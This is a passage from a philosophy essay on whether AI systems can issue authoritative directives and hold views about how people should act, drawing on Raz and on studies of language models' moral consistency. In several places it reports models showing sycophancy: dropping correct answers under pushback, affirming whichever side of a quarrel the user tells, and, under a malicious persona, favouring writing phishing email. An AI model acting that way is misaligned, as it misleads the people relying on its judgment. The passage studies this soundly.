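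A third group of philosophers attributes machine speech to people. In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) argues that language-generating systems can author original messages, but that ultimate responsibility for them lies with persons or companies, or with nobody. As Williams and Bayne describe it, he compares this to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is her father's. Green and Michel give the example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses every fine it issues.

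This works best when an identifiable person or organisation is behind the machine. Nobody has endorsed the assistant's reply to the woman whose brother wants a loan. Even when somebody has endorsed the output, Butlin and Viebahn distinguish a person who reads out a script, and so only conveys what somebody else has to say, from a spokesman with discretion, who makes his own claims about what his employer thinks. The spokesman therefore needs the abilities that speaking for oneself requires. The AI agent looks more like the spokesman, since the firm's managers may never have considered the shop in Mill Road. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, objects more generally that commitments in speech are directed at the particular speaker, so assigning responsibility to an owner leaves a gap.

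People can, however, make a machine's text their own directive by adopting it. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) recounts how the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, adopted an ordinance in 2023 that ChatGPT had produced from a councilman's 49-word prompt. He revealed this only afterwards. Rabanos and Spaić argue that law can exist without any intention behind its creation, but the ordinance does not show this, because the councillors intended to enact the text in front of them and so made it the council's directive.

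### From assertions to instructions

Some arguments about assertion do not carry over to directives. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that people assert things as part of a cooperative exchange, in which speakers respect their listeners by taking account of what the listeners want from the conversation, and listeners owe them the same respect in return. He concludes that language models are not cooperating, and so cannot assert, because people do not owe them this respect. Orders don't require this kind of cooperation. A sergeant can order a recruit to clean the floor without taking any interest in what the recruit wants from the conversation.

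Butlin and Viebahn's requirements for assertion carry over to directives with some changes. An instruction need not describe anything, but it can have the function of guiding what people do, as the navigation app's phrases clearly do. Their sanction requirement comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. Giving orders has norms too; officials, for example, should not issue orders outside their remit. If speakers must be open to sanction to make assertions, they probably must be open to it to give orders. However, that would be a condition on taking part in the practice, and a machine could get an instruction across without meeting it.

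To cover directives, Grice's account needs only to replace the belief with an action. But imposing a duty differs from passing on information in a further way. Almotahari quotes Freiman and Miller, who ask why an airport announcement should stop being an assertion when a computer makes it over the same loudspeaker, since passengers learn the same thing. Whether it is an assertion hardly matters to a passenger who wants to know her gate. Almotahari allows that language models might be like reliable clocks, from which people can learn the time without anyone telling them.

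Suppose, though, that the loudspeaker plays the words "Leave the terminal." If this is a reliable sign of fire, the fire gives the passengers a reason to leave. They have a duty to obey only if someone with the right to clear the terminal has ordered them to leave. A machine can therefore pass on knowledge without performing a speech act, but it probably could not impose a duty by telling people what to do unless it performed one.

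Green and Michel doubt that their account of machines as proxies extends to speech acts generally. Orders are a promising case, since people have long sent them through messengers, but the recipient may not know whether anyone is behind the message. In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens asks whether an email that contains an order really gives one, now that the reader cannot be confident that a human wrote it. For the freelancer, the important question is whether the firm stands behind the message, which it can do even if no employee wrote it.

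### Ten answers to one question

A directive that reaches people must still meet the identification condition. Suppose a user describes a job offer to an assistant and asks whether to accept it, then asks the same question in nine new conversations. Seven of the ten replies are "accept" and three are "refuse". The replies can differ because the program usually selects each fragment of text partly at random.

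As with the conflicting replies about the brother's loan, nothing marks any of the ten replies as final. If the user compares the salary with the commute, decides that accepting is better, and follows one of the seven, she has not identified a directive independently of her reasons. The replies may have drawn her attention to something she had missed, but in that case they helped her judge for herself rather than replacing her judgment.

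She might instead follow whichever answer came first, which would let her identify the instruction without weighing anything. Such a rule isn't absurd, since an arbitrator's award is final partly so that the losing neighbour cannot keep asking for another. But the rules of the arbitration make the award final, and neither neighbour can change them alone. Only the user's own resolution makes the first reply final, and she can abandon it if she dislikes the reply. If she adopted it after reading all ten replies, she may have done so because she wanted the first answer.

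The first answer also depends on chance. If the probability of "accept" is 70%, about three in ten people who have the same reasons and ask in the same words will get "refuse" first. This does not necessarily disqualify the answer, since two honest arbitrators might also decide the same dispute differently. But the neighbours agreed beforehand to treat one arbitrator's award as settling the matter, and the user has made no such agreement about the first reply.

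Following the majority has similar advantages, since she only has to count. Counting shows her only which reply the model is more likely to produce, and ten replies do not establish even that very firmly. If both replies were equally likely, she would still see seven or more "accept" replies about 17% of the time. If the probability of "accept" is 70%, another batch of ten would give a majority for "accept" about 85% of the time, a tie about 10% of the time, and a majority for "refuse" about 5% of the time.

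She could ask a thousand times and remove nearly all of this uncertainty, but she would only become more certain of the model's tendency. If refusing is better for her and the model tends towards "accept", asking more often makes the majority answer more likely to be wrong. The user has also constructed the majority answer herself, because no rule connects the ten conversations. When a panel of ten judges splits seven to three, by contrast, the court's rules make the majority view its decision, and the judges vote knowing this.

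A company could supply the missing rule by running the model ten times on each question and displaying only the most common answer, or by saving the first reply and displaying it whenever the same user asks again. The user would then have one answer, which she could identify without weighing her reasons. The failure therefore comes from how the company has set up the assistant, and a different machine, or the same one with different software, need not have it.

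Problems would remain even if a system always gave the same answer to the same words. Stone and Stojnić cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that chatbots frequently abandoned correct answers when challenged and often repeated users' mistaken assumptions. Suppose that users who mention their enthusiasm for a job get "accept" and users who mention their doubts get "refuse". Each user could easily identify her instruction, but it would only repeat her own inclination, so following it would not improve on her own judgment.

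### Verdicts on the four machines

The caseworker's risk score does not communicate a directive on either reading. By convention, an 8 stands for a range of estimated probabilities, so it has a kind of meaning that tree rings lack, but it conveys only an estimate. Any directive to investigate at 8 comes from the managers, who communicated it when they announced the office's rule. The caseworker can tell what the rule requires by reading the number.

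The navigation app communicates a directive on the weak reading, which the driver can identify without comparing routes. It does not on the demanding reading, as nobody seriously suggests that a route-finding program intends drivers to recognise its intentions. Its developers do have intentions, but attributing the instruction to them does not help much. They expect the driver to turn because the route is quick, not because she recognises that they want her to. The instruction is therefore closer to a signpost than to the policeman's wave.

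On the weak reading, the language-model assistant communicates a directive if Stone and Stojnić are right about meaning, because "You should talk to him first" conventionally tells the user how to act. The assistant fails the identification condition when its answers conflict and nothing makes one of them final. On the demanding reading, the answer depends on whether the assistant can have intentions. Even if it can, Butlin and Viebahn's argument would count against it, because they also require that it have something to lose.

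The AI agent has the strongest case on the weak reading. Its message goes to a particular freelancer and names a shop and a deadline, and she can tell what it requires without considering whether the photograph is worth taking. If a later message changes the deadline, people at work would ordinarily treat it as replacing the earlier one. On the demanding reading, the firm may still communicate the directive through the agent. For the agent to communicate a directive of its own, it would have to be able to intend that she act partly because she recognises its intention. Getting forty photographs by Friday would not prove that it can, because the messages would work just as well if the freelancers thought only of the firm and the fee.

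## What it takes to have a view on how others should act

A sign in a car park reads "Drivers should reverse into the bays". The sentence is about how people should act, but any view about parking belongs to the manager who put up the sign. A machine can likewise output a sentence containing "should" without having a view that the sentence expresses.

Raz did not explain in 1985 what having a view involves, but the job he gives an authority suggests that it means judging what other people have reason to do. Suppose one arbitrator studies the damaged wall and another draws "60–40" out of a hat, and both announce the same figure. The first would give the same answer tomorrow if nothing had changed, would decide a similar dispute the same way unless he saw a relevant difference, and would reconsider if the deed turned out to be a forgery. The second has formed no judgment that he could keep,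 extend or correct. A judge who dies an hour after ruling still had a view, because having one depends on what she would have done if she had lived.

The judgment must also be about reasons. A fox may believe that the henhouse is open and want a hen, but it has no opinion about whether the farmer ought to lock up. Similarly, a machine could have beliefs about roads or prices and still have no views on how anyone should act. Some philosophers think that judging what someone ought to do is more like having a preference or a plan than a belief. This matters less here than it might, because the main theories of belief have close counterparts for desires and intentions.

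### Inner representations

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an inner state that represents it as true and plays the right part in guiding action. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) similarly defines an intentional agent as having states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. For example, List goes to the kitchen because he believes there is tea there and wants some. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also approaches its title question by examining internal representations and dispositions to act.

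The best argument for this account is that two people can behave alike even though only one of them has an opinion. A clerk who understands the housing benefit rules and a clerk who copies answers from a crib sheet may give identical rulings all week. But they reach those rulings differently, and the difference shows when a case isn't on the sheet.

But a system needs more than a representation to have a view. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a state can carry information without being a belief, and that even creatures with beliefs have other representations too. Someone who daydreams about rain represents rain without believing that it is raining. The paper distinguishes beliefs from other representations by the standards of correctness that apply to them. Someone who believes it is raining is mistaken if it is dry, while someone who only daydreams about rain is not.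 By the same reasoning, a view about what a driver should do is mistaken if her reasons do not support it.

The child-welfare program represents the probability of harm, but not what the caseworker should do. The navigation app comes closer to representing what the driver should do, because the route it selects causes it to play "turn left". But the same code could route parcels through a warehouse, and parcels have no reasons for action. The app's developers assumed that drivers want the quickest route, but the app doesn't represent this as something that could be true of one driver and false of another.

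Language models are harder to dismiss. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) gives a standard explanation of their success, that they represent features of the world and use these representations to select text. They may also represent whether sentences are true, since tracking the truth is often useful. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe an example from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in which Anthropic's model Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before Claude had produced any of the new line, a pattern of activity representing "rabbit" appeared in the network, and the line then ended in "a starving rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin argue that this pattern served essential functions of an intention because it preceded the line, steered the writing and brought about what it represented.

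Planning a rhyme is still very different from judging what a woman should do about her brother's loan. To show that the assistant has a view about the loan, researchers would have to find a state in the model that represents the considerations as favouring one course for her, and show that this state produces the advice. For the AI agent, which runs on the same kind of model, they would also have to rule out the simpler possibility that it represents only what will get forty photographs by Friday, and not whether people should do the work.

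### Interpretation from behaviour

We accept that an arbitrator has a view because of what he says and does, without examining his brain. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) observes that people pass this test and apples do not. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a related account from Robert Stalnaker, on which a belief is a disposition to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if one's beliefs were true.

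If surgeons found unfamiliar machinery inside the arbitrator's skull, the neighbours would be astonished, but they probably wouldn't conclude that he had never held an opinion about their wall. This is the strongest reason to accept interpretationism. The main worry is that it counts too many things as having minds, and DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that it does so with artificial systems. Interpretationists can reduce the problem by requiring that the mental description do better than any simpler description.

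The risk score fails that test because adding up the weighted facts gives the score exactly, and supposing that the program thinks the family is dangerous doesn't improve the prediction. For the navigation app, "it plays the phrase for the quickest route" is as short as "it wants the driver to arrive early and believes that the ring road is slow", and predicts the same instructions.

The assistant has no comparably simple description. A user cannot predict its replies from billions of numerical weights, but she can often predict them by supposing that it wants to be helpful. Beckmann and Butlin report that Goldstein and Lederman (2025) try to predict language models' behavior by attributing to them a desire to be helpful, honest and harmless, along with any goals the prompt specifies. If the assistant reliably gives advice that fits one understanding of what siblings owe each other, interpretationists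 have good reason to say that it has a view on the subject.

The AI agent's behaviour is also easier to predict if we suppose that it has goals. If a photograph is late, it will probably send a reminder. But this is evidence that it wants the photographs, not that it thinks the freelancer ought to be in Mill Road by noon. Suppose the agent learns that the street is dangerous today, although the freelancer is willing to go and would deliver the picture on time. If it withdraws the instruction for her sake, that is some evidence that it has a view about her reasons, because we would not predict the withdrawal just from its wanting the photographs.

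Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids part of this dispute with the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it has beliefs. A defender of machine authority could say that a similarly defined quasi-view is enough for Raz, since it would explain why the machine issues one directive rather than another. An opponent would then have to name something an authority needs that a quasi-view lacks. The most likely candidates are consciousness and a capacity to respond to reasons.

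### Answering to reasons

On this account, having a view requires being able to treat considerations as counting for or against it, and to adjust it accordingly. Someone whose opinion about a road doesn't change with the evidence still has an opinion, though a bad one. But someone whose remarks about the road were unrelated to any reason for or against using it would not be judging it at all. This fits Raz's service conception particularly well, because an authority that could not respond to its subjects' reasons could not base directives on them.

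List requires something similar of what he calls moral agents, who can judge what is right or permissible and act on those judgments. Animals cannot do this, even if they have beliefs and goals. He borrows Philip Pettit's word "conversable" for agents whose actions people can challenge with reasons, and who can give reasons in reply. List's requirement is about an agent's judgments of its own choices, while Raz's view condition is about judgments of other people's. Both involve much the same ability, although a person may use it well when advising her friends and badly when running her own life.

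The risk score responds only to a fixed list of facts. Even if the caseworker knows that a vindictive former partner made all of last year's reports, she cannot make the program discount them. The navigation app responds to accidents and closures, but it gives the same instruction to a driver who is late for work and one who would happily take a longer route to see the sea. Both programs respond to facts that are often reasons, but neither can consider whether a fact is a reason for a particular person.

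A user can tell the assistant almost anything that bears on her decision. If she mentions that her brother once lent her money when she was desperate, the advice may well change, and the assistant can offer an explanation of why. In this respect it is more responsive than an official who answers every objection by citing the rulebook. But chatbots also abandon correct answers when a user pushes back without giving a reason. An arbitrator who always agreed with whoever had complained last would be very responsive, but he would have no view of his own. Human judges are not immune to pressure either, so an output must count as a judgment if reasons affect it often enough and pressure affects it rarely enough. Experiments are needed to find out how well language models meet this standard.

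The AI agent may be less conversable than the model inside it. If the firm's software lets the model send messages and release payments but not move a deadline, nothing the freelancer says can change the deadline, even if the model generates text acknowledging that she is right. A junior official can be in the same position when she has to deliver a directive she disagrees with.

List describes two ways of building a machine that makes moral judgments. Engineers can program moral rules into it, or they can train it on many examples, such as thousands of traffic situations paired with the morally desirable response to each. He thinks a rule-based system is easier to check beforehand but a trained one may come closer to human judgment. Training on examples should also help a machine treat like cases alike. But this training would not by itself show that the machine revises its verdicts for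 good reason, since the machine might reproduce a pattern of verdicts without being able to tell when the considerations behind the pattern no longer applied.

### Whether the holder must be conscious

*AI Wellbeing* distinguishes "narrow" accounts of belief, which identify it with dispositions to act, from "wide" ones, which add dispositions to have experiences. On a wide account, part of believing that a bridge is unsafe might be a tendency to feel alarm when a bus drives onto it. Wide accounts are attractive because they explain why a very capable calculator may still seem to have no opinions. It can produce all the right answers, but nothing seems to matter to it or strike it as true. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, makes the related complaint that Chalmers's account concentrates on the mechanics of conversations with language models and leaves out experience.

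Hardly anyone thinks that the risk-scoring program or the navigation app is conscious. Language models might be, but even that might not help the assistant to have a view. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Jonathan Birch (2025) thinks the only plausible candidates for consciousness in these systems are the hardware running a model and the individual forward pass, a single run through the network that produces one fragment of text. A reply such as "You should talk to him first" takes several passes, and one piece of hardware may process many people's conversations at the same time. So something in the data centre could be conscious without having considered the brother's loan.

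A stronger objection to requiring consciousness is that it would exclude some of the clearest examples of authority, parliaments and courts, which are also the ones Raz cared about most. Few people think a court has experiences beyond those of its judges. If only something conscious can hold a view, a court has no view of its own and so fails Raz's condition.

### What committees show

A court can hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose a housing tribunal must order a repair if the boiler is faulty, the tenant reported the fault in time and the lease makes the landlord responsible. Its three members vote on each point separately, and the outcome follows from the votes. Ann doubts only that the boiler is faulty, Ben doubts only that the tenant reported it in time, and Chloe doubts only that the lease makes the landlord responsible. Each point passes by two votes to one, so the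 tribunal orders the repair, although all three members think the landlord has no duty to make it.

List also cites formal results showing that a rational group's attitude on a question cannot generally be a function of its members' attitudes on that question alone. In extreme cases, no member shares the group's attitude. He argues that we should take such attitudes literally because social scientists cannot make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as agents. If an explanation needs a property, that is a provisional reason to think the property is real. This reason doesn't extend to every collection of people, because treating the pedestrians in a street as one agent doesn't improve any explanation.

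List also suggests that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social. A firm's procedures take in information, combine it and produce decisions, much as a program does. He sees no reason in principle why agency, if it can exist in brains and committees, could not also exist in electronics.

The tribunal shows that the holder of a view need not have a single mind like a human being's, but not that a view can exist when nobody has considered any of the reasons. Ann, Ben and Chloe each examined the evidence, and people made every judgment from which the tribunal's conclusion followed. List discusses a similar objection that an organisation responds to reasons only because its members do, and a machine has no members. He answers that what matters is whether the organisation as a whole responds to reasons, by whatever mechanism, and that a machine would need a different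 one. He accepts that the cases differ, since people make up a group but only cause a machine to exist and behave as it does.

List's answer is reasonable as a defence of what is possible. If a machine responded to reasons as well as a good tribunal does, it would be hard to dismiss merely because it has no members. But the comparison gives no independent evidence that any particular machine responds that way. Our evidence that a tribunal does comes largely from what we already know about people. List said in 2021 that there was still a big gap between the goal-directed behaviour common in AI systems and moral agency.

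Critics have challenged both sides of the comparison between groups and machines. List notes that Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) deny moral responsibility to robots and collectives alike. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how individuals coordinate their intentions. Someone who denies that groups have views can consistently deny that machines do, but she must then explain how a statute meets the view condition, perhaps by attributing the view to individual legislators or by relying on the words "or be presented as". *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects to List's proposal that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it is "moral" or someone else takes on liability for it. The paper considers the first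 option too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking quality. This objection is about regulation and leaves open what machines are capable of.

### Whose view it would be

When an arbitrator gives an opinion, we know who holds it, but this is less clear when an AI assistant replies. The view expressed could belong to the trained network, something that exists only during the conversation, the character the network presents, the developer, or whoever wrote the assistant's instructions.

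Chalmers does not think people talk to the network itself. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, he objects that a model is an abstract mathematical function, that it does not change during a conversation, and that it behaves too differently across contexts to have a single character. He thinks they talk to what he calls a thread, the sequence of processing linked by a conversation's accumulating record.

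This affects how we should interpret the conflicting replies the user got when she asked about a job offer in ten conversations. If the network holds the view, it has contradicted itself. On Chalmers's account, she has consulted ten advisers, seven of whom favoured accepting, and none of them need have been inconsistent. But each adviser exists for only one conversation, so she has almost no record by which to judge it. She would have to rely on the record of similar advisers, as someone might trust a new thermometer because others from the same factory have been accurate.

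Birch doubts that anything in a conversation with an AI system lasts long enough to be an adviser. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, quote his argument that a data centre in Vancouver may process one step of a conversation, another in Virginia the next step, and a third in Texas the step after that. He compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment and being told that a transcript makes them all the same doctor. Keeling and Street reply that two running copies of one model are functionally identical, so the fair comparison is with a second doctor who has all of the first one's memories and dispositions. They acknowledge that this works only if the copies run the same model, and companies sometimes switch models during a conversation.

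Beckmann and Butlin add that the transcript is not the only connection between the steps. As a language model processes each fragment of text, it stores intermediate results that later steps use. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the step after the first hundred fragments draws on 64,000 of these connections (8 in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 fragments). A copy of the same model on another machine can rebuild these results almost exactly, but a different model has to process the transcript afresh and produces its own results. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a change of model probably brings a literal change of mind, whereas Chalmers would say that the thread continues.

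This disagreement matters less for authority than it first seems. A harbour master's closure notice stays in force when her successor takes over, because the office continues and, under its rules, so do its notices. Authority requires something that lasts long enough to form the judgment behind a directive. The stored results suggest that a single conversation with one model may meet that requirement, if the model can form judgments at all.

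Beckmann and Butlin think that earlier writers paid too little attention to personas, the relatively stable characters that a network can adopt. They cite Gilg and colleagues (2026), who found a direction in a network's internal activity that tracks how much it favours a task. With the usual assistant persona, activity in that direction was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but with a malicious persona it was strong for the phishing email. So the network may have no view of its own beneath the personas, and Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the idea that each persona is a separate mind. They leave open whether such a mind is confined to one conversation or spans every conversation in which the persona appears.

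In a small experiment of their own, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had started describing itself as conscious. They altered only the stored results from its earlier replies, moving them towards the ordinary assistant persona. When asked who it was, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times, while the altered one called itself a language model every time. The text of the conversation was the same, so something besides the transcript had sustained the character. They describe the result as preliminary.

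Some characters affect a model only superficially. Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) reportedly found that when models played historical figures, their internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact. If a bank instructs its assistant to be "Max, a strict money coach", Max's disapproval of the loan may therefore be like an actor's lines, and any real view would belong to the underlying persona playing Max. For Mallory, even that view exists only within the make-believe.

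Keeling and Street argue instead that the user and the model create the character together, each predicting what the other thinks, much as two players of Dungeons & Dragons jointly sustain the characters in their game. They think this character is real and has beliefs and desires, because nobody could predict the conversation efficiently without it. If they are right, the view about the loan exists partly in the brain of the woman who asked for advice. That complicates the case for machine authority, because the neighbours went to an arbitrator to get a judgment independent of their own. The model might still contribute enough to correct the woman's mistakes, but she could not treat the character as a wholly separate judge.

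Raz's Goldbach example makes it hard to attribute the view to the developer, because someone who holds a general opinion has not judged everything that follows from it. List makes a similar point about responsibility. He compares the designers of an autonomous system to parents, who help shape their children but are not usually responsible for what those children do as adults. Whoever wrote the instructions is sometimes a better candidate. If a bank has told its assistant to advise customers against lending to relatives, then "Don't lend him the money" passes on the bank's view. But if the bank wrote only "give prudent advice", nobody at the bank has judged what this customer should do.

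The firm may hold the view expressed in the message about the shop in Mill Road. If a firm can have views that none of its employees share, the AI agent might be one of the means by which it forms them, as the voting procedure is for the tribunal. List expects the boundary between social and electronic hardware to blur in roughly this way. But the tribunal's members had considered every point on which its order rested, whereas no employee has considered whether the freelancer should go to Mill Road. So the firm has a view on the matter only if the language model's processing counts as considering it, which representationalists and interpretationists would judge by different tests. Otherwise, the firm has merely presented the message as if it had a view.

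## Experiments on whether language models hold stable views about conduct

Whether a language model's processing counts as considering a question depends partly on how its answers change when the question changes. An arbitrator who has judged a dispute may change his ruling if he sees new evidence, but not if his clerk retypes the file in a different font. Researchers can test a model by changing something that should make no difference and comparing its answers. A different answer is evidence against the model having a view only if the change was irrelevant, which is clearer in some experiments than in others.

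The experiments asked language models questions, as a user might, and tested their answers. None of them had a model give instructions to workers, so the results are relevant to the AI agent only because it runs on a language model.

### Rewording the question

In an early study, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent moral advice, and that the advice influenced people even when they knew it came from a chatbot.

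Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments depended heavily on details such as whether the options were labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". Such labels give a person no reason to do anything. Oh and Demberg concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgments could not be upheld, because the way the options were presented had distorted the results.

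In the first study of *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to a range of models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, where omission bias is a tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to equal harm from acting. They found the same bias in a second study with 490 participants. The models, except GPT-4o, also tended to answer "no", so the wording of a question affected which course a model recommended. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, people often prefer inaction too, but the human participants did not share the tendency to say "no".

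Someone who favours doing nothing may hold the view, as many moral philosophers do, that causing harm is worse than allowing it. A preference for the word "no" is harder to defend, because a model that answers "no" to both "Should she tell her husband?" and "Should she keep it from her husband?" has advised the woman against both of her options.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models, some more recent, on 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured by the road. In the first version, her friend is waiting for her word to put it down, and the question is whether she should have him do it. In the second, he is about to put it down, and the question is whether she should stop him. Someone who thinks the deer should die quickly will answer "yes" and then "no", while someone who opposes killing it will answer "no"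 and then "yes". The table gives the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Same outcome favoured in both versions | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.4% | 11.0% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.7% | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.4% | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.0% | 6.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.8% | 45.0% | 2.3% |
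| Gemma-3-12B | 44.0% | 55.0% | 0.9% |

A model that answered at random would favour the same outcome in half of the pairs, so Gemma-3-12B did no better than chance. The best models did much better, even though Lee and colleagues chose hard dilemmas. They started with dilemmas that had no clear answer and kept those on which a model gave opposing verdicts when it played adherents of five moral theories. On a random sample from the larger set of 657 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both questions only 8.3% of the time. Lee and colleagues did not test people on the dilemmas, so the results don't show whether a human adviser would be more consistent than the models.

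In every pair in the test by Lee and colleagues, "no" is also the answer that means not intervening, so the test cannot separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Cheung and colleagues did separate them. GPT-4o, their one exception, also had the lowest rate of double "no" answers in the test by Lee and colleagues. This may be significant, but it is only one model.

The models in the table had to answer in one word. When Lee and colleagues asked Gemma-3-12B to reason step by step first, it favoured the same outcome in 67.0% of pairs. It gave two "no" answers much less often (9.6%) but two "yes" answers much more often (23.4%). When asked instead for a tentative answer, then the best case for the opposite, then a final answer, the model favoured the same outcome in only 18.8% of pairs. Hearing the best objection might change an arbitrator's mind, but we wouldn't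 expect it to make his rulings depend more on the wording of the case. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model's reasoning after its first answer may just rationalise that answer. If so, an assistant that goes through the considerations before answering has a better claim to have judged the matter than one that answers first and explains afterwards.

These tests also require an answer. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), which gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas that people had already answered, reports that the models occasionally refused, replying that as AIs they had no moral preferences, and that a follow-up request made them choose. People with no opinion on a question will also answer arbitrarily if someone insists. An arbitrary forced answer suggests that the model has no view on that question, but it may still have views on others.

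People's moral judgments also vary with how a dilemma is set up. *A moral Turing test* describes the finding that people are less willing to sacrifice one person for the greater good if they must push him onto the tracks themselves, and reports a similar effect in two GPT-3.5 models. But many people think that pushing someone is a morally relevant difference, so this effect is weaker evidence of inconsistency than a change caused by relabelling the options. The omission bias is a fairer comparison. People have a milder form of it, and nobody concludes that they have no moral views or that none of them could be a judge, so a stronger form should not by itself make a model fail the view condition. The tendency to say "no" is more damaging, because the human participants did not have it and no moral principle explains it.

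### Hearing the other party's story

An arbitrator's ruling should not depend on which party brings the case. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2026) tested whether models meet this standard, using 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users judge whether they were in the wrong. In every conflict, the users had decided that the poster was not in the wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other party's side, and the models then had to say whether the narrator of each version was at fault.

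In tests run from March to September 2025, the eleven models cleared both narrators in an average of 48% of the conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o, 65% for DeepSeek-V3 and 68% for Llama-3-8B. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models affirm whichever side the user presents instead of applying a consistent moral standard, a pattern they call moral sycophancy.

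The models may instead have been responding to two different stories. Each narrator describes the quarrel in their own favour, and a model judging one version cannot see the other. An arbitrator who heard only one neighbour might well clear that neighbour, whichever one it was. One of Cheng and colleagues' results supports this explanation. When they rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the model was no longer openly judging its user, GPT-4o still cleared both parties in 35% of conflicts, and the rate for Llama-3.3-70B hardly changed (67% before and 68% after). If flattery explained most of the double acquittals, the rewriting should have made them much rarer, although a model might still have guessed that the user was the person in the more sympathetic role.

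The models could also give only two verdicts, so a model that thought neither party was at fault had to clear both, even though the forum has a separate verdict for such cases. The score leaves out cases where a model blames both narrators, so a model that blamed everyone would get a perfect score without having judged any of the conflicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15% therefore doesn't show that it was consistent in the other 85%. A better test would give the model both accounts and vary only which party was asking.

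Cheng and colleagues say that people would back only one side of each conflict, but they did not test this. The Reddit users had read only the original posts. Some of them would probably have cleared the other party too if they had read only that party's version.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test on newer models with 1,000 of the pairs. They compared answers given through the API, which developers' software uses, with answers given through the public app or website. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both narrators in 82.3% of conflicts through the API but in 43.0% through the public version. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the public version than through the API.

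Companies often add instructions, safety mechanisms or memory to the public versions, but Klem and Peters could not tell what caused the difference. They suggest that an emphasis on social harmony in Chinese culture might help explain DeepSeek's lower rate, but the same company provides both interfaces, so culture could explain the gap only if it affected one of them more than the other. They also describe the public version as more principled in this respect, but they cannot establish this from their measure, because that version might have blamed both narrators more often.

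According to Klem and Peters, an earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues found more flattery from GPT-4o through the developers' interface than in ChatGPT, and almost no difference for GPT-5. That study scored open praise in twenty-turn conversations, whereas Klem and Peters measured one-word verdicts, so the results may differ because of the methods as well as the models. Both studies make it harder to say whose view a reply would express. A member of the public consults the network together with whatever the company has added to it. If DeepSeek's app has a view about her quarrel, it may not be the view a developer would get from the same network.

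Klem and Peters also gave each pair to the public versions three times, in new conversations. In 91.4% of cases, the result (both narrators cleared, or not) was the same all three times. If each result had been a coin toss, all three would have matched in only a quarter of cases. A model that rarely cleared both would match more often than that by chance, but these verdicts still appear much steadier than the replies in the job-offer example. However, a model that always cleared whoever was speaking would also give the same result every time, so steady results don't show that a model is judging the conflict.

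Two further results suggest that some models do better than the 48% average implies. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (2026), a student project that examined the benchmark, Wang found less moral sycophancy in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. This fits the improvement Lee and colleagues saw with step-by-step reasoning. Cheng and colleagues reduced the rate to 23% in their best case by training a model further to favour responsibility.

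Other experiments put pressure on a model after it has answered. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes changes from a correct answer to an incorrect one, which it calls regressive, from changes in the other direction. Only regressive changes suggest that the model gave up a sound judgment because the user insisted. Klem and Peters cite SycEval, in which models switched to the user's answer 58.2% of the time, but that rate combines both kinds of change. On moral questions, the effect of pressure seems uneven. *The Moral Cost of Agreement* found that strongly positive inducements had weak or even opposite effects.

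Gemini was the most sycophantic model in SycEval and the least sycophantic in *ELEPHANT*. The two measure different abilities, since SycEval mainly tests whether a model keeps to a factual answer, while *ELEPHANT* tests how it treats the user in a personal matter. For the view condition, the best evidence would come from tests in which a model gives a practical judgment and the user then objects without offering a reason.

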